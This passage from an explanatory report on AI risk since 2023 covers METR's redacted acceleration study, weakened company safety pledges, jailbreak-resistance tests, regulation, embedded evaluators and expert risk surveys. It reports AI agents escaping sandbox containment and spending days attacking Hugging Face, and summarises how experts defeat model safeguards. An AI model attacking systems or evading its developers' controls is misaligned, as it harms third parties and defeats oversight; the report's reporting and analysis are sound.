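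The main disagreement is about which of these cases is closest to reality. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of significant ones. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check the part of the assessment most relevant to future progress.

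In their February review, Bengio and colleagues had left open whether AI progress up to 2030 would stall, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. METR's assessment makes a stall in the next year look less likely, at least at one company. It is much weaker evidence of a dramatic acceleration, because the scores would also fit a one-off doubling followed by steady progress.

### A low risk and a crossed threshold

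Alongside its own study, METR reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated research in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research at the time. Anthropic took "dramatic" to mean roughly a doubling.

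The two findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if developers reach it before the danger becomes high. A model can double the speed of research without being able to cause a catastrophe itself. The danger comes from what the faster research produces and how little time people have to prepare for it.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that it was increasingly uncertain about the risks. Its best tests of its models' research ability had saturated, so they could no longer show how close the models were to the threshold.

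*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the same document with the private one, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

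The public statement was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would have taken it to mean that the company was safely below the threshold, when it was so close that its own researchers weren't sure whether it had crossed it. Nobody outside Anthropic would have known this without METR's access to the private version.

### Less time for safeguards

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, wrote in response to METR that the pace of AI progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his reply in full. This is too simple because risk also depends on defences, but faster progress does leave less time to build them.

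Suppose that at the old pace, a test gives 24 months' warning before models can do something dangerous, and the necessary safeguard takes 18 months to develop, so it is ready six months early. If progress doubles in speed, the warning shrinks to 12 months. That leaves six months without protection, even though the models are no more malicious than before and the safeguard is just as good.

AI could also speed up work on safeguards. If it halved that time too, the safeguard would take nine months and be ready three months early, which is still only half the original margin. Some safety work probably benefits as much as other AI research, since both involve writing code and running experiments. Other defences, such as passing laws or replacing a hospital's old computers, will hardly speed up at all.

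Leaders of the main AI companies share this concern. In a statement that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced in his newsletter, they warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and said that society might need the option to buy time. The finding is a reason to think that near-term risk has risen since 2023. Its effect on total risk depends on whether the defences people will need can keep up.

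### How far to trust these assessments

The companies that METR inspects decide what it sees. For the study of acceleration, Anthropic could also redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the findings depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but let METR publish its main conclusions about risk. METR's researchers did not all agree on how to interpret the evidence, so other experts might well have reached different conclusions from it.

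McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is a reasonable one against publishing the full version, but not against letting a few more independent people read it. Zvi endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the full version.

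NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments and depends on donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A subtler problem is that METR needs the companies to invite it back. It has still been willing to criticise them, as its review of the February ratings shows. METR has also acknowledged that the methods it used in its first review of Anthropic, in 2025, would have failed against a company trying to game them.

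It is also not obvious which way Anthropic's interests would bias the result. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings. Investors like to hear that risk is low, but they also like to hear that the products are improving twice as fast as before. Because reporting fast progress could help Anthropic, the claim can't be treated as more credible on the grounds that it was an admission against the company's interest.

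Words such as "low" cause a different problem, because Anthropic gives no probabilities with its ratings. One reader might take the change from "very low" to "low" to mean that the risk doubled, from 0.1% to 0.2%, and another that it grew 200-fold, from 0.01% to 2%. Even a doubling could matter a great deal if the harm is a catastrophe. METR's agreement that the risk was low doesn't resolve this, since METR and Anthropic could have had quite different probabilities in mind.

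The assessments have also had too few editions to establish a trend. The International AI Safety Report and Anthropic's full risk report have each had two, and METR has published one study of acceleration, at one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the participants had to approve any private evidence that METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. METR also stated that the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions it marked, which makes this assessment easier to check than the November study.

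In late 2025, METR announced that it would regularly assess the whole industry. A second round with the same four companies and the same questions would allow the first comparison over time that does not depend on one company's self-assessment.

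## Records of safety practice, safeguards and regulation

In 2023, GPT-4 was fairly safe because it couldn't do much. Models can now do much more, so safety depends increasingly on defences. When GPT-4 came out, no AI company had published rules on what it would do if a model proved dangerous, and neither the European Union nor the United States had a law in force on frontier models. Companies, governments and outside inspectors have since put many more safeguards in place. But the leading companies have withdrawn some of their strongest promises, and defences against hacking and rule-breaking AI agents have not kept up with what the models can do.

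### The first safety frameworks

A *safety framework* is a company's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the underlying idea, which is that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must ensure that ordinary users can't easily get it to do so. People who disagree about how soon such a model will exist can still agree to this commitment.

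Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months, and by September 2024 sixteen companies had promised frameworks of this kind. The leading companies' frameworks have since become fuller but less binding.

### What Anthropic tightened and what it dropped

Anthropic's original policy sorted protections into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels, and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the protections of the next level. In May 2025 the company applied level 3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because the model might have been able to help novices build biological weapons. The main addition was a set of classifiers to filter out dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop these filters, which is plausible, since it needed them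 to comply.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy.

| | Earlier versions | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If models outgrow the safeguards | Pause training | No promise to pause alone |
| Security against well-resourced thieves | A requirement at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Filters against help with chemical and biological weapons | In use since May 2025 | Kept |
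| Published assessment of overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The first row attracted the most attention. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

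Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops and the others don't, the ones with the weakest protections set the pace of development. Suppose the leading company's models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and its careless rival's would carry 5%. If the leader pauses and the rival takes over, the risk goes up.

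This argument is valid, but it depends on the rival carrying on regardless. A pause by the leader could lower the risk if it persuaded governments or other companies to act, and a company that has already given up its promise is less likely to find out whether it would. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but it dropped the promise because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. It has kept a conditional version, under which it aims to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

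Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. Both can be true, because the promise Anthropic gave up was about future models.

METR thought Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Past that threshold, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a strong case that even groups backed by leading states couldn't cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is less demanding. It includes ambitious research projects on security, detailed logs of its AI development and tests of how its models behave. If METR is right, the gap between what Anthropic recommends and what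 it promises already matters.

Anthropic's account of what went wrong with its original policy points to a deeper weakness in if-then commitments, which is that a company may not be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had expected to know. But once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but a less careful company could use the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

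Anthropic had weakened another promise earlier, with less publicity. In 2023 it promised to define level 4, including the tests that would warn of level 4 dangers, by the time it reached level 3. When it released Claude Opus 4, it had set general capability thresholds for level 4 but had not published the detailed tests, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out. The company replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the original. Later versions of the policy do replace earlier ones, which is why outsiders can't rely on it. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them in about the first seven months of 2026.

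### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, publishes a regular report card on AI companies called the *AI Safety Index*. The summer 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if models approached certain red lines. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

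Google DeepMind has broadened its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. It remains unclear who at the company could stop a release against its executives' wishes. OpenAI has a broader set of tests than its rivals and works with a variety of outside testers, which earned it first place for risk assessment. But its leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers also asked it to assess the risks of using a model internally before the model is in broad use there, rather than afterwards. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed why rules that apply only to public releases aren't enough, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible.

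All four companies also used to ban military use of their models, and all four gradually reversed this between 2024 and 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Institute's staff collect evidence on each company from public documents and from a survey the companies can answer. The July 2026 edition covered nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The final score is the average of their assessments, on the American scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0.

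The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The July 2025 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | C | D+ or lower | D+ or lower |
| July 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) |
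| December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C |
| July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Whether scores have improved depends on the starting point. Of the seven companies in both July editions, six scored higher in 2026, though Anthropic gained only 0.02. Elon Musk's xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. Since December 2025, however, four companies have dropped at least one grade and only Meta has risen. Companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ in this area, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F.

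A flat grade is hard to interpret. If the experts apply absolute standards, as they are supposed to, Anthropic's practice barely improved in a year when the longest time horizon on METR's tasks rose from about 2 hours to 16. But experts who have seen more capable models may expect more of the companies, so the same grade could hide a real improvement. The indicators also changed. The "current harms" area had five in July 2025 and nine a year later.

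The panel may also be stricter than most experts. It includes David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who says companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. A strict panel would lower all the grades without affecting the trend, unless the panel itself has become more worried. The experts saw no evidence dated after 3 June 2026, so their grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack or anything the companies promised after it.

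### How long safeguards hold

AISI tests safeguards by having experts try to defeat them, which measures their strength more directly than a grade does. A *jailbreak* is a method of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for many different requests. In one test on biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak that was already public. In a test of another model, released six months later, this took over 7 hours and required a new method. AISI describes this as roughly a 40-fold increase in effort. The two models came out in 2024 and 2025, and there is no comparable figure for 2023.

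But AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The 40-fold figure also compares only two models, in one of the best-defended areas. Some recent models still failed against simple, widely available methods, and safeguards on subjects other than biology were often much easier to get past. Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models do. In one public competition, models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much work the company put into them.

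Strong safeguards now seem to cover hacking too. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final version. The strongest safeguards in these tests therefore resist an expert for about a working day. That would stop most casual users, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. It would do little to stop an intelligence agency, or a novice who obtains an expert's method before the company blocks it.

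### Open-weight models

Companies can block a jailbreak only while they control the model. With an *open-weight* model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Users can then cheaply train it to stop refusing harmful requests and run it without filters, and the developer can't fix copies that people already have. Developers could instead remove dangerous material from the training data. Early evidence suggests that this works, but it isn't clear how well it can remove harmful abilities without affecting useful ones.

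Safeguards on a leading closed model therefore offer protection only until an open-weight model can do the same things. In late 2025, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by four to eight months, and noted that the gap had narrowed over two years. With a lag of that length, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, between August and December 2026. This estimate is rough because the gap comes from general measures of ability and may be longer for hacking or biology.

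So although the best safeguards became much harder to defeat, the period for which they matter became shorter. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which people can prepare for an ability that criminals don't yet have. Its value depends on how quickly people prepare, since six months is plenty of time to fix well-maintained software but far too little to pass most laws.

### Defences outside the model

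Anthropic used this approach with Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. On 9 June, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had a head start of about two months before others could use such a model at all, and that head start continues for as long as the safeguards hold.

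No comparable programme existed in 2023, when there was also less need for one. The number of attacks the programme prevented is unknown. The surge in break-ins that autumn suggests that finding flaws early doesn't help organisations that never install the repairs, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the attackers were using old weaknesses.

Some software may need fewer repairs. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made code that other programs use. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before a proof would work. A computer can check each proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, so AI progress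 has helped this defence as well as attacks.

Each proof covers only the property it states, though. For one library, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. It doesn't protect against attacks that use an employee's stolen password. The 123 libraries are also a tiny part of the software in use.

Biological defences are harder to speed up than software repairs, which a programmer can publish the same day. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation in the United States or Europe. Regulators can move much faster in an emergency, as they did with COVID-19 vaccines, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute the treatment.

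### Rules in force

The European Union has the most extensive law, the AI Act, which was still a draft in 2023. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that developers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including loss of control and chemical and biological weapons. The AI Office can open investigations, demand information, carry out inspections and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

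In July the EU also postponed its rules on "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring and policing, to December 2027 or later. The rules on general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk, took effect on time. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will use them.

US states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws. These laws make part of a voluntary practice mandatory, so a company can't stop publishing. But companies still decide most of what the frameworks contain, so one that drops a promise to pause can comply by publishing the weaker framework.

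Amodei, who supported the state laws, argued in June 2026 that transparency was no longer enough. He wants independent testers to examine the most capable models before release and the government to be able to block dangerous ones, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. He thinks policy is at least a year behind the technology. Such rules would apply to his company, Anthropic, and its competitors alike, so they would solve the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause.

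The federal government already has some power over model releases in practice. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results in October 2023, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly rules out licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as de facto licensing.

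This is a stronger form of control than anything that existed in 2023, because the government has made a company take models off the market. It is hard to say how much safety it provides. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders can't check whether its decisions depend on how dangerous a model is. This administration or a later one could also stop using the power without changing any law.

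On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has ruled on these allegations. If California wins, AI companies will have a financial reason to contain their agents even where no AI law requires it.

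### Declarations

Several other agreements from autumn 2026 create no legal duties. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both claim to comply after very different checks.

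On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration about what companies should do, but far fewer countries signed it.

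### Embedded evaluators

The most ambitious promises of 2026 were to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said in September that it would do this, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same on 12 September.

Safety practice started from a low level in 2023. METR had tried out early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and it rejected the description of this work as an audit in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, though people sometimes called it one. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right to publish its findings and no formal expectation that they would affect a release. Companies also promised the British government early access to models in 2023. Haven (2024) reported in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had provided this access by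 June 2024, but that it was uncertain whether OpenAI had.

Anthropic has gone furthest in keeping its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. METR's heavily redacted study of acceleration at Anthropic came out three weeks later.

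Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs permission to publish. It has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is reviewing part of the next. The problem with Accenture, a consulting firm, is that it also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

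OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are much narrower than Altman's promise.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
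| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' inner workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo's staff may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions before the work is done. These are improvements over 2023 because readers will know what the assessors couldn't check.

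The critics are still right that the assessors don't have employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to interview staff. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams.

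OpenAI replies that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This reply is less convincing because the company recently fired three safety employees who were closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

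In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi points out the more important omission that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A study of the models alone would miss a failure like the one before the July attack, when staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

So far, Anthropic has given METR something close to what it promised, while OpenAI has signed agreements for smaller projects. Even complete access wouldn't guarantee useful results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about a model outside the test settings. But more people will be working on the problem. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

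### Which defences kept up

According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the second International AI Safety Report found that technical safeguards were improving and companies had made more commitments, but that safety practices could not keep up with the risks. These findings are consistent, because safeguards can improve a great deal while the danger still grows. In the earlier example of 100 would-be killers, a hundredfold rise in ability left the danger unchanged only because safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 attempts. If they had stopped 90, the danger would have grown tenfold, even though stopping 90 is a big improvement on stopping none.

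The best evidence that defences kept up is in biology. Companies use their strongest filters there, and experts now need hours instead of minutes to defeat the best of them. The largest laboratory trial found no large benefit to novices, even with the companies' misuse filters switched off. But Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in its own classifiers, and users of open-weight models don't need a jailbreak. The extra danger from novices since 2023 is probably modest so far. Trained people are a greater concern, partly because they would find it easier to run an open-weight model without safeguards.

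Defences against hacking appear to have fallen behind the attackers, judging by the autumn's surge in break-ins. Project Glasswing and machine-checked proofs are impressive. In the long run, AI may help defenders more than attackers, because a software fix protects every user who installs it.

Defences against loss of control are the hardest to compare, because GPT-4 hardly needed any. In July 2026 OpenAI had a sandbox, network controls and monitoring, which is more than anyone used to contain a chatbot in 2023, yet its agents still spent days attacking another company. The Safety Index reviewers' phrase "detection is not prevention" fits what happened. A weak agent in a poor sandbox is safer than a strong agent in a fairly good one, so danger can increase even as more safety work is done.

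Companies have also retreated from their promises to pause. This may have changed little, since nobody knows whether any of them would have kept such a promise. But it was the only voluntary measure meant to make the speed of development depend on the state of safeguards. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. The European rules and the American use of export controls could become that replacement, but neither yet requires companies to slow down when safeguards fall behind.

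All this is more worrying for near-term risk than for total risk. Inspectors who understand how AI companies work, a European office with legal powers, and cheap methods of proving software secure will be more useful in a few years, provided that the most dangerous models aren't built before then.

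## Surveys of experts and forecasts

Unlike the risk assessments, surveys of experts go back to before 2023. But only one large series repeats the same question about existential risk with similar respondents, and its latest answers date from December 2024. The median answer was 5% in 2022 and 2023 and 10% in 2024. Over the same period, researchers came to expect very capable AI almost two decades sooner. That shift is better evidence of higher near-term risk than the change in their estimates of existential risk.

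### Three rounds of the same survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest and longest-running of its kind. The survey had 738 respondents in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means that people survive but lose control of their future.

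Respondents also estimated when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Those for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the latest round.

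| Survey | Median p(doom) | Mean p(doom) | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5% | 15.7% | about 2060 |
| 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers give very high probabilities.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released between the first two rounds. Researchers moved their expected date about 13 years earlier, but their p(doom) hardly changed. These results are consistent because the p(doom) question has no deadline. It covers total risk, which doesn't have to rise just because the date is closer.

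AI Impacts asked a related question about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Anyone who quoted only this question would report that risk had fallen. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a different team asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2019 and found a median of 2%.

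### Whether researchers' p(doom) doubled

Globaia's *Faster Than Oversight* gives as one of its eight headline numbers a doubling in the median researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, from 5% in the 2023 survey to 10% in the 2024 survey. This is correct, and both medians answer the same general question, so the increase doesn't depend on a change of wording. Comparing different questions could have produced the same doubling within the 2023 survey alone, because AI Impacts asked another group that year about catastrophe caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was already 10%.

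But the doubling reflects a fairly small change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. Suppose 51 of 100 researchers say 5% and 49 say 10%. If two of the 51 switch to 10%, the median rises from 5% to 10%. Something like this seems to have happened. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on which of three wordings they saw. In 2024, 51% did so across the three wordings combined. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

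The 2023 and 2024 surveys also had different respondents. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. Portfolio adds that researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026. Globaia writes that over half of researchers "now" give at least a one in ten chance, but the answers predate the blackmail experiments, Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't show how researchers reacted to any of them.

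The 2024 respondents also disagreed widely. A quarter gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania concludes that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that experts in this field can't agree on anything. He is right that the 10% median isn't a consensus. But a commenter on his article made the good point that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, since both are far too high to accept.

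### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023, *Forecasting Existential Risks*). In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear war and other dangers made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

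| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | about 2% | 12% |

The experts estimated that extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of debate between the two groups barely narrowed the gap.

Globaia converts these figures into yearly risks by spreading them evenly over 75 years. The superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 1 in 20,000 a year and the experts' 3% about 1 in 2,500, compared with the 1 in 10,000 that regulators tolerate for a single dam. This gives a sense of scale, but the risk probably varies from year to year. If most of it falls in the decade when AI first overtakes people, the yearly risk in that decade is much higher than the average.

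### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much more alarming numbers. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the study in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. According to the trade publication IDM, the experts came from 37 countries and worked in academia, industry, government and civil society.

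The panel considered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated those within their expertise. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. In a scenario with practical, cost-effective measures against AI risks, both figures fell to about 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%.

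The Delphi study's definition of a catastrophe explains much of this. It meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Seventeen thefts the size of the $6 billion Binance loss would pass the financial threshold without any deaths. The tournament's definition required about 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi study's, and Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in such tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe that large by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%.

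Adding up the 18 risks would also be misleading, because the categories overlap. An engineered virus could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so one event could make several of the forecasts come true. If the risks were instead independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against reading their results as evidence that it is high.

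The comparison between the study's two scenarios may be its most useful part, because the same people applied the same definitions to both. They thought ordinary precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by nearly half. They did not say how that chance had changed since 2023, and there was no earlier round of the study.

### Why the surveys don't form a series

Someone who arranged the best-known figures by date could easily conclude that experts had become far more frightened.

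| Date | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | Published AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| December 2024 | Published AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Late 2025 | Delphi panel | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest risk |
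| February 2026 | 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

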